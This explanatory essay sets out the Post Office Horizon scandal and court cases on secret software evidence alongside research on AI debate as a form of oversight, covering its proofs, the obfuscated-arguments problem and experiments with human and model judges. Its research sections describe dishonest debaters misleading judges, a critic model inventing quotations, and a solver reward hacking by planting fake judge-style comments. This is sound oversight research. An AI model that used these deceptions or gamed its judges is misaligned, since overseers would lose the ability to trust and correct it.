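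The inquiry's first volume, published in July 2025, covers the harm to victims and their compensation. About 10,000 people were then eligible for compensation, and families had attributed 13 suicides to Horizon, although Williams could not reach a definite finding on the cause. None of the volume's 19 recommendations concerns computer evidence. Later volumes are supposed to set out the evidence on who knew what, but none had appeared by the end of November 2026.

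Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption. It promised to publish a summary of the responses, but its page still showed none in September 2026. In its response, the academic project PROBabLE Futures (2025) argued that the sub-postmasters' failure to rebut the presumption shows why the burden of proving reliability should move to prosecutors and software developers.

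The Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew may have done more harm than the presumption. Section 69 might not have saved the sub-postmasters, since someone at Fujitsu would probably have been willing to say that Horizon was working. But under it the Post Office would have had to raise the question in every case, and the defense would have had the name of someone to question. In the group litigation, Fraser complained that the court was usually told only that "Fujitsu say X", with nobody to question. The presumption also made non-disclosure more effective, because a gap in the evidence counted in the Post Office's favor.

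A practical objection is that a modern section 69 might cover every text message and email, and prosecutors can't call a software engineer each time. The ministry therefore suggests limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and leaving out what a device merely records. The distinction is sensible, but the ministry wrongly treats breathalyser readings as merely recorded. A breath-testing machine calculates its result, and a review of the code in New Jersey found an error in one machine's calculation.

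### Three American cases

Cybercheck met resistance much earlier than Horizon did. Its Canadian maker, Global Intelligence, said the tool used machine learning on publicly available online data to place a suspect's devices at a crime scene. The founder testified in American cases that it was more than 90% accurate, and prosecutors used it in murder trials that ended in convictions. Then defense lawyers began asking how it worked. NBC News reported in 2024 that a New York judge had excluded Cybercheck evidence because prosecutors had not shown that the tool was reliable or well accepted, and that an Ohio judge had excluded it after the founder refused to disclose its method.

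Much like the sub-postmasters, these defendants couldn't test the claim because they lacked access to the material they needed. Although the judges didn't supply that material, they held its absence against the prosecution, and nobody had to prove that Cybercheck had put the wrong person at the scene.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court was more lenient about secrecy. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge saw a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The report rated Loomis as high risk, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison. The company treated the weights behind the score as a trade secret. The court upheld the sentence, partly because Loomis could check the information about himself that went into the program and because the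 judge had other reasons for it.

For future cases, the court required each score to come with written warnings, including that the method is secret, that nobody has validated the tool on a Wisconsin population, and that some researchers have questioned whether it overstates the risk posed by minority offenders. The court also said that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. These limits are useful, but a judge can't tell from a warning whether a particular defendant's score is too high, or by how much. Loomis could check the inputs, but the ruling gave him no way to check what the program did with them.

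Houston's school district rated teachers with a program that estimated how much each had improved pupils' test results, and it could use low scores as grounds for dismissal. The software company kept its method secret even from the district. The teachers' union sued, and its expert couldn't reproduce the scores, despite having much more access than any individual teacher would get. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial, because teachers with no meaningful way to check their scores might lose their jobs by mistake.

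The teachers lacked access and could not test their scores, and the fourth condition was in doubt as well. The district had told teachers that it would not promptly correct a score even if it found a mistake, because changing one meant rerunning the analysis for everyone, which could alter other teachers' scores. As a remedy, the judge suggested overturning the policy of using secret scores for such decisions, which would not require the company to reveal anything. The case settled that October, before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify.

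## How does AI debate work, and when should it favour the truth?

Jason Coyne could show the High Court where Horizon had gone wrong because he had Fujitsu's error records and knew how to read them. In AI debate, the overseer gets similar help from a second AI system, which is rewarded for exposing the first one's mistakes. Researchers have proved that this could let the overseer settle questions far beyond what she could check alone. The proofs assume that she will recognize a mistake when she sees it, and that the honest debater either can find the mistake or isn't required to by the rules.

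### The game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic version. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and might be told to choose whichever system "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, so neither system benefits from helping the other fool the judge. Developers would use debate mostly for training. A system that has learned to win by giving good answers could later answer questions without a debate.

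Suppose someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of passports, but she can follow each reply. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali had already beaten Alaska. Not letting debaters switch answers keeps debates short, since they follow only the line of argument that the two sides most dispute. The judge can decide from that one line, much as an amateur can guess which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game.

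Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, but they give a reason to expect it. In one example, the debaters can see a photograph and the judge can't. The honest debater says a green spot is a cat's eye. The liar, who has claimed the animal is a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass. But grass would also show green above or below the spot, so the liar needs another lie to explain why it doesn't, while the honest debater needs to find only one place where the story fails.

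To find out how far debate could extend a judge's reach, they replaced her with a computer program that has to finish in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The debaters got unlimited computing power. The program alone can answer questions in a class called P. If one debater may show it a solution to check, it can handle the larger class NP. If a second debater may reply, the judge can settle whether Alice has a statement x that survives every possible reply y to the question q:

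∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Here H is the judge's verdict, and the symbols mean "there is an x such that for every y". Each extra round adds another "there is" or "for every". With a polynomial number of rounds, perfect play gives the right answer to any question in PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it would need exponential time. One example is who wins a turn-limited game of Go from a given position. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, since real systems have limited computing power and human judges are not programs.

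### One false step in a thousand

Suppose the dishonest debater presents a 1,000-step calculation in which only step 618 is wrong. The honest debater asks for the result after step 500. It is correct, so the mistake comes later. The result after step 750 is wrong, so the mistake lies between steps 501 and 750. Each question halves the stretch that could contain the error, and after ten questions only one step is left, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The judge checks only that step. An argument of a million steps would take only twenty questions.

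This works because the honest debater can tell at each point which half is wrong. If it can't, it has to guess, and its chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. The judge would do about as well by checking one step at random, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. To have a 95% chance of catching it, she would need about 3,000 random checks, three times as much work as reading the whole argument.

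### Questioning a copy of the opponent

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team at OpenAI tested debate with people as debaters and judges. They used short, tricky physics questions, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater had to defend a wrong answer. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, but free-form debates didn't work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to take control of the conversation.

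The team then made debaters split their arguments into separate claims and argue about one disputed claim per round. Dishonest debaters responded by exploiting ambiguous words. For example, there are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but a debater might say that there are five, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. Both counts are correct if "between" includes the endpoints, but the total then includes 5 twice. If the opponent objects to the double counting, the debater can say that the second range starts after 5. If the opponent objects that only 7 lies in that range, the debater can include 5 again.

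In this case the opponent could ask what "between" means before choosing where to attack. Asking stops working when an argument contains more unclear terms than the judge has time to read about. In the iceberg debates, "the displacement due to the iceberg" could mean several quantities, and the right answer could depend on which one the debater meant.

The team's solution was a form of cross-examination. The system saves a copy of each debater at the moment it makes a claim. The opponent can later question that copy and quote its answer to the judge. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it can't choose the meaning that best answers the current attack. If copies consistently say that the range starts after 5, the opponent attacks the claim that it contains two primes. If they give different answers, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

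This resembles impeaching a witness with an earlier statement, except that the questioner can obtain one whenever it needs to. Courts get part of the same benefit by keeping witnesses out of the room while others testify. The team couldn't copy people, so it suggested bringing in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, or returning to the disputed claim and replaying the debate from there.

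The rules let a debater ask its question perhaps ten times and choose which answer to show. If a language model gives its usual answer 95% of the time, the chance of at least one odd answer in ten is about 40%. A dishonest debater could hurt an honest opponent by quoting only the odd answer, so the judge would need to see all ten.

Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose "yes" answers have exponentially long proofs. Without copies to question, the debaters can settle only what they can describe within the transcript. If the result halfway through a calculation is a trillion digits long, a liar can describe it vaguely and adjust the description later. With copies, the honest debater can ask a copy of the liar for a single digit. The answers then work like an enormous document that the liar wrote in advance,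 and the judge reads a few lines of it.

The argument for this result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that each knows how copies of the other would answer. The team thought the second assumption was reasonable when the debaters are two copies of one model, but copies that prepare opposite sides may not think about the same things.

The rule also leaves practical problems. A debater can give answers too evasive to contradict anything, although it then shouldn't be able to rely on the claim it refused to clarify. A dishonest debater does best if its answers surprise its opponent but match those of its own copies, so the team suspected that the game has no stable best strategy for training to reach.

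### Errors that neither side can find

Cross-examination can force a debater to commit to an argument, but the opponent still has to find the error in it. In one practice debate, Elizabeth Barnes played both sides of a question about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She believed that, ignoring friction, the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used a principle about pressure in moving fluids to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but couldn't find the error when playing the honest debater.

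Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and they found a general way to construct such arguments. A debater who has to defend a false claim F picks some statement A that neither side can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. It then asserts both A and "if A, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of the two is false, but nobody can tell which without settling A. The debater defends each statement in the same way, using a new unsettled statement each time. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which.

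Cross-examining a copy doesn't help here. The copy can identify the conclusion as false but not where the argument fails, so it can answer every question consistently, much as a sincere but mistaken eyewitness can.

A judge who distrusts long arguments with many essential steps may reject honest ones, and a dishonest critic can always say that there must be an error somewhere. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees one debater defend a complicated argument while the other doubts it without naming a flaw, and almost any step she checks turns out to be correct. Barnes and Christiano could construct dishonest arguments of this type for every physics question they were studying, and saw no easy way to tell them from honest ones.

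A debate needs a rule for who loses when no one can find the flaw in an argument. Under the original rules, the challenger lost unless they could show what was wrong with the argument. English courts treated Horizon's figures in a similar way. Reversing the rule isn't enough, because a critic could then defeat any long, correct argument just by expressing doubt.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, judges can trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with their own computing power. This reduces what debate can settle from the complexity class NEXP to the much smaller class MA, where the proof has to be short enough to write out in full. They thought this would rule out many important decisions. A human expert can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

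### Writing out every step

The simplest protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) solves this problem when the whole argument is short enough to write down. One debater writes out all the steps, the other names one it believes is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the earlier example, the challenger can read all 1,000 steps and find the error at step 618, so it doesn't need to guess which half contains it.

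The name means that the protocol is efficient for both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the argument itself, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however many steps the argument has. This requires that a person could judge each step and that the debaters can accurately predict those judgments. The protocol also uses cross-examination, in which the debaters and the judge can question copies of the debaters that don't communicate with each other. With a language model, one can create such a copy by deleting the earlier messages before asking.

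People disagree about some judgments, so a second version uses probabilities. Suppose an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because it has a clear methodological flaw. The AI must estimate what share of people would agree that the flaw is clear, say 75%. If its opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the AI wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to that estimate. If changing the probability of each judgment by one percentage point can move the final result by K points, the protocol needs a number of human judgments proportional to K². It therefore saves little work when small changes across many judgments can greatly change the conclusion.

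An argument that a person can check may also be too long for anyone to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this can happen even when the AI's own reasoning is short, because a single step for the AI may take a thousand steps to explain to a person. The debaters can then explore only part of the argument, and the obfuscation problem returns.

### Making the prover find the flaw

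Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two debaters different jobs. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. The estimator doesn't have to find a false one. It only gives the probability that each is true, and the prover must then pick a probability that it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The prover's reward for a challenge is

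s × (t − p)

where p is the estimator's probability and t is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. The prover sets s to 1 if it thinks the probability is too low and to −1 if it thinks it is too high. Human judgment supplies t only in the last round. In earlier rounds, the protocol compares the estimator's probability for a claim with what its probabilities for the next set of subclaims imply.

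To see why this stops obfuscation, suppose all 1,000 steps of the bad argument are in a single round. The estimator knows that one step is false but not which, so it gives each a 99.9% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know which one is false either. If it picks a step at random and says that 99.9% is too low, it gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, which averages zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. The prover gets a separate reward that rises with the probability the estimator gave the prover's answer at the start, but that probability was low. So the prover gets almost no reward for the false argument, even though nobody has found the error.

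Suppose instead that all 1,000 steps are true. A dishonest estimator can still give each step a 99.9% probability of being true and claim that one of them is probably false. The honest prover gains only 0.001 by challenging any step, so the estimator can reject a correct answer with almost no penalty. The protocol's guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore holds only if the prover's argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if making each subclaim wrong with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. A chain of 1,000 essential steps has a ρ of 1,000.

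A conclusion that rests on many separate pieces of evidence is much more stable. Suppose 600 of 900 studies find that a drug works. A critic has to discredit 150 of them to remove the majority. To make this look likely, a dishonest estimator has to give each of the 600 a 25% chance of being fatally flawed. A prover who knows they are sound then gains 0.25 by challenging any one of them, and ρ is only 4.

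If the prover can split its argument into stable parts that it knows how to answer, it is rewarded for honesty against any estimator. If it has no such argument, an estimator with somewhat more computing power can still keep a dishonest prover's average reward down. The protocol therefore errs in the safer direction, by rejecting some correct arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the paper in July 2026 after finding an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability differently.

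Stability also affects how much training is needed. With three rounds and ten subclaims in each, a challenger who picks at random finds a single error about once in 1,000 debates. In prover-estimator debate with a ρ of 4, the corresponding number is about 4³, or 64, ignoring constant factors. But the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so each round must have few subclaims. Brown-Cohen and others (2026) analyse a related quantity, debate query complexity, which is how much human oversight a debate needs.

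Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect arguments to be stable in empirical science and law, where people combine many uncertain pieces of evidence. That seems right for a case with several independent witnesses, but not for a prosecution that depends on a single DNA result. Mathematical proofs usually aren't stable either, so the paper suggests using a proof-checking program such as Lean to verify the mathematical parts of an argument.

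The guarantee is also about averages over many questions. It gives a reason to expect that training will reward correct answers, but the result of any single debate is only imperfect evidence, so a supervisor deciding about one agent's report can't rely on the average.

### When the judge is wrong

The mathematics behind all of these protocols assumes that the human judgment at the end is correct, or correct on average. Random mistakes are fairly easy to deal with. If each judge is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if all three share a misconception, they will give the same wrong answer, and adding more judges who share it won't help.

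A dishonest debater can also look for misconceptions that judges share. For example, many people in the surveys of potential jurors that Epstein cited believed that violence makes an eyewitness more reliable. Suppose that belief is the only false step in a 1,000-step argument about a robbery. The honest debater finds the step in ten rounds and shows it to the judge, who agrees with the liar. Judges could be right about 99% of all possible steps and still decide most debates wrongly, if a liar can build its arguments around the other 1%.

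Irving and colleagues raised this worry in 2018, noting that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They suggested using majority votes, giving more weight to better judges, and avoiding questions that people can't judge well. The work on doubly-efficient debate left open whether its results would hold if judges got some of the questions wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical result by Voudouris and others that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Diversity helps only if the jurors have different misconceptions, and some mistakes about memory or statistics are so common that even a diverse jury may share them.

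The judge may also fail to use a good objection. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports tests on code and logic puzzles in which debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims.

### How far is debate like a trial?

Irving and colleagues consider legal argument a useful analogy for AI debate, because experts in court explain details to judges and jurors who don't know the field. Debate and trials both rely on opponents with conflicting interests and a neutral decision-maker. In both, the judge can usually accept what neither side disputes, which saves time but is risky if both sides share a mistake.

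A defense lawyer, however, has to argue for her client, while an AI debater can choose its answer, and both debaters may choose the same one. This removes one source of misleading advocacy, though the OpenAI team assigned sides in its experiments to make sure that somebody lied. An error also does more damage in debate than in court. A jury can still believe the rest of a witness's testimony after one point is impeached, but in the basic game, a debater loses if its opponent exposes one flaw. When many weak pieces of evidence add up to a strong case, the debaters would have to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack only an overstated one.

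The theory also assumes a fairer contest than most trials provide. Irving and colleagues want the debaters to be about equally capable and suggest using the same model for both, whereas many wrongly convicted defendants had no expert.

Trials need discovery because one side often holds the evidence. The formal debate models need no such rule, since both debaters see the whole question from the start. Irving and colleagues even suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes as it works) to make lies easier to detect. But if one AI system ran the experiments and its opponent sees only the write-up, the opponent may be unable to show that the write-up omits runs that went badly, even if it suspects this.

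## Do debates help people and models judge correctly?

Researchers have people or weaker models judge debates about questions with known answers to test whether judges recognize a mistake when a debater points it out. Judges usually do better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who may be arguing for the wrong answer. But judges who could have answered the question alone often gain nothing from a debate, and some do worse. Training AI systems to win debates can improve their answers, though it can also teach them to fool the judge.

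### The first experiments

In 2022, Parrish and others had people debate questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about long texts. The debates lasted one or two turns and did not make the human judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, Michael and others got a better result with longer, more flexible debates about stories that the judge could not read. According to a summary in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), this format helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 replaced them.

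*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debates between models helped judges answer questions correctly. The judge saw a question about a story and two possible answers, but not the story itself. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which had the story, argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and software checked which of their quotations came from it. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after a debate. Model judges became more accurate when the researchers selected debaters' arguments purely for persuasiveness, but less accurate when they did the same for a consultant arguing without an opponent.

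Debate may have helped here mainly by showing the judge passages of the story. Kenton and colleagues tested this on nine tasks with several model judges. In three of the tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, and debate helped every judge except the weakest. In the other six, including mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge could see everything the debaters could, and debate did little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. Even in the tasks with a hidden article, a judge that read the article did better than one that heard a debate about it.

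### People who start with the wrong belief

Supervisors usually have some opinion on a question before they judge it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued using scientific sources, and the judges could ask questions over three rounds. The researchers collected 448 debates and 448 consultancies, in which the consultant argued for the right answer about half the time.

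Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, because consultants arguing for the wrong answer often misled judges. Judges abandoned the right answer in about half of the 140 sessions where they began with it and the consultant argued against it. This resembles what happened to witnesses under cross-examination, except that here the judge was under pressure. An opponent offers some protection. Judges with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates.

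The paper reports that debate helped the mainstream group most, with final accuracy 15.2 percentage points higher in debates than in consultancies. Debate made both the mainstream and skeptical groups about 7 points more accurate than their own first answers, but consultancy made the mainstream judges 7.5 points less accurate and the skeptical judges 5 points more accurate. So the study is better evidence that debate helps people with either outlook than that it helps one group more.

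Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners. About half started with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each person answered one specific question on the topic, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. In a debate, two copies of the model each took three turns of up to 100 words.

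Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, a statistically significant gain, but showed no real change among people who questioned a consultant (51.3% to 48.8%). However, the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Guessing between two options gives the right answer half the time, so a group starting at 41.3% might rise a little just by guessing again. Comparing the final scores avoids part of this problem, but the percentages are consistent with groups of only 92 and 80 people, and a nine-point gap between groups that small could easily be chance. Rahman's similar finding makes this one more convincing.

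A score of 57.6% is also not much to rely on when guessing would get 50%. Confidence helps to identify the more accurate verdicts. When people judged a debate alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% of their answers after the debate were right, compared with 74% of the answers they gave with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An overseer could act on confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking, but raising the confidence threshold from 75 to 85 left only 27.6% of the answers and hardly improved their accuracy.

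Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a different point from the one they had read about, to test whether they had learned something about the topic as a whole. Of these, 58.4% answered correctly, almost the same as in the main debate group. This might mean that people could apply what they had learned to the other point, but the result was not significantly better than chance.

### Does a jury do better than one judge?

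Carro and colleagues combined their participants' answers into group votes to find out whether several judges do better than one. The group votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident people's votes had more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result for people in the study.

Most of this improvement came from the debate itself. Individual answers were right 61.3% of the time. A simple majority vote added only about one point, and weighting votes by confidence added about three more. If each person is right 61% of the time and people make mistakes independently, a majority of three should be right about 66% of the time. The smaller gain from simple voting may be due to chance, or people may have tended to make the same mistakes.

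Discussion did not help people judge more accurately. In another part of the study, groups of two to four people read the debate and then discussed the question for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after. When people discussed the question with two AI models, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Panels of models sometimes did worse after discussion. Each panel had three judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each told to hold either a true or a false belief about the topic. When the judges had to agree, the panel's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during discussion. The main cause was conformity. Judges who were outnumbered changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority.

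Nor did these discussions reliably favor the right answer. When panels did not have to agree, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 17.7% of the time. On panels of different models, they gave up right answers less often (18.7%) than they corrected wrong ones (25.8%). Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of seven identical models got slightly worse. Adding more judges without mixing the models did not significantly improve accuracy.

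These results support the theorists' warning that extra judges don't help much if they share a misconception. But each judge in the mixed panels also had a different invented persona, so the benefit may not have come from using different models. And a model instructed to hold a false belief may not behave like one that is honestly mistaken.

### When a model judge benefits

Model judges given no instructions about what to believe also had mixed results. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the stronger models had probably seen the relevant facts in training and had little to learn from the debaters.

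Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at when debate succeeds and when it fails. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a program could check. One model proposed a solution, a critic commented on it and was free to agree or disagree, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, called a consultancy, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. No model had to argue against its own assessment of a solution.

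The researchers tested five pairs of debater and judge models. They scored the judges on macro-F1, a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. Debate raised the score by about 14 to 16 points for three pairs, although a simpler prompt halved the gain to 7 points for one of them. The other two pairs gained nothing.

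In the three successful pairs, debate cut by 7 to 10 percentage points the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved, and the judge rejected few additional right ones. The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge worked through the critic's objection before accepting it. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge largely stopped checking solutions itself once there was a critic. One of these judges treated the critic's view as testimony to summarize, and the researchers found independent checking behind only 16% to 31% of its correct verdicts with a critic, compared with 67% to 82% without one.

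These experiments can't show whether the critic's lack of skill or the judge's lack of checking matters more, because the two always occurred together. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule. Even so, the pattern gives developers something specific to measure before they rely on a debate.

On the successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. So debate mostly passed on the opinion of a better reviewer, the critic, to the judge. This is useful when the critic is trying to be right, but the judge needs to check that opinion more carefully when the critic gains by misleading it.

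Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and letting the two sides reply to each other changed few verdicts. The earlier study by Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between one round and three. These results fit poorly with the theory of debate, which relies on many rounds to locate an error. They are better evidence about the value of a second opinion than about the value of extended debate.

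### Why the results differ

The table shows accuracy before and after each protocol, or without and with help in Khan and colleagues' experiments.

| Study and judge | What the debaters had that the judge lacked | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khan and colleagues, people | The story | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, models | The story | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues, people | Scientific sources | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
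| Carro and colleagues, people | Knowledge of an unfamiliar topic | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | Probably little | 84.4% → 76.6% | 85.3% → 78.9% |

The gains are largest when the judge lacks information that a debater can show them. A quotation from a story the judge can't see may settle the question at once, and using it takes no special skill. If the judge already has all the facts but can't reason through them, the debaters have to explain the reasoning, and the judge has to follow it. AI supervisors face both situations, since they may not have read an agent's logs or may be unable to follow its mathematical proof. Success with hidden stories is weak evidence that debate helps when the judge can't follow the reasoning.

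The gap in ability between judge and debaters matters too. Carro and colleagues think debate may work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not much weaker. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues on text questions with no hidden article, the weakest judge and a judge that was the same model as the debaters both did better alone than after a debate. But people were presumably further behind Claude Opus 4.5 than any of the proprietary models were, and debate still helped them. Perhaps a judge just needs to be able to follow an argument, which may not depend on knowing much about the topic. None of these studies varied only the gap in ability.

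The choice of baseline can make debate look better than it is. In most of these experiments, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always sides with the consultant will be right 50% of the time. Khan and colleagues' model judge came close to this, siding with the consultant about 90% of the time, according to Julian Michael in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. In a debate between a right and a wrong answer, the judge can't side with both debaters.

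Outside the laboratory, an AI system normally chooses which answer to defend. When Kenton and colleagues restricted their comparison to cases where the model defended the answer it would have chosen, the model was right on 84% of the text questions that had no hidden article. A judge that always believed the model would also be right 84% of the time, while catching none of its mistakes. The actual judges came close to doing this, since they found the model about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong.

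Judges caught many more wrong answers when an opponent was present, but they also rejected more right ones. This trade is worthwhile if accepting a mistake does more harm than rejecting a correct answer. If an AI system is right 95% of the time and its mistakes do little harm, an overseer might reasonably prefer to believe it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy, and that many mistakes in the 2023 experiments with human consultants happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

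### Training debaters to win

The debaters in these experiments mostly followed instructions, with at most some selection among their arguments. The theory is about systems that have learned from many debates which arguments win. Such learning could make debate more useful if the best way to win is to find real mistakes, or less useful if there are easier ways to persuade the judge.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model by having it debate copies of itself about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. Its reward was the judge's confidence in its side, so the training did not use the correct answers. As the debater improved, the judge became about 4 points more accurate. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge had no such effect.

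By the end of training, the debater quoted nearly twice as much of the story as at the start, while the consultant quoted 70% less. The consultant also repeated itself more, and its methods worked less well on a judge it had not trained against. Having an opponent seems to have made unsupported assertions less effective.

But the judge also benefited when the two sides didn't answer each other. Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge two independent consultants side by side, each defending a different answer. The judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debate and 68% for a single consultant. Most of debate's improvement over a single consultant therefore came from seeing the case for both answers.

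*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studies a more serious problem, known as reward hacking. Developers sometimes train a model on the verdicts of another model that acts as judge. The first model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards go up while its answers get worse.

Their experiment used competition mathematics problems. A Gemini model wrote a solution, and a weaker Gemini model judged it eight times. The solver's reward was the share of favorable verdicts, so six out of eight gave it 0.75. In the debate version, a critic first attacked the solution and received the remaining 0.25, so each rejection by the judge raised the critic's reward. The same model was trained as both solver and critic, while the judge never changed. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

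Without a critic, the solver learned to cheat by inserting comments made to look like the judge's. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Accuracy rose at first and then fell.

With a critic, the solver did not develop these tricks, and its accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

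(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

Kenton and colleagues care more about the stability than about these two points, and they are probably right. Developers who have no correct answers to compare with can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, so they need a method whose accuracy doesn't collapse if they train too long.

### What the critic learned

Facing an opponent did not by itself make the critic honest. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favored long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will normally lead to this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the debaters. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it, but a short limit makes it harder to explain a subtle mistake.

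Instructions did not keep the critic honest either. The researchers prompted it to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but doing so usually brought no reward, and by the end it rarely conceded. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled about the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and this often persuaded the judge.

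Letting the solver reply helped this weak judge a lot. The solver became almost as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no replies. So another round can help when the judge is easy to fool, even though it made little difference in several other experiments. The replies were disappointing, though, because the solver used capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct.

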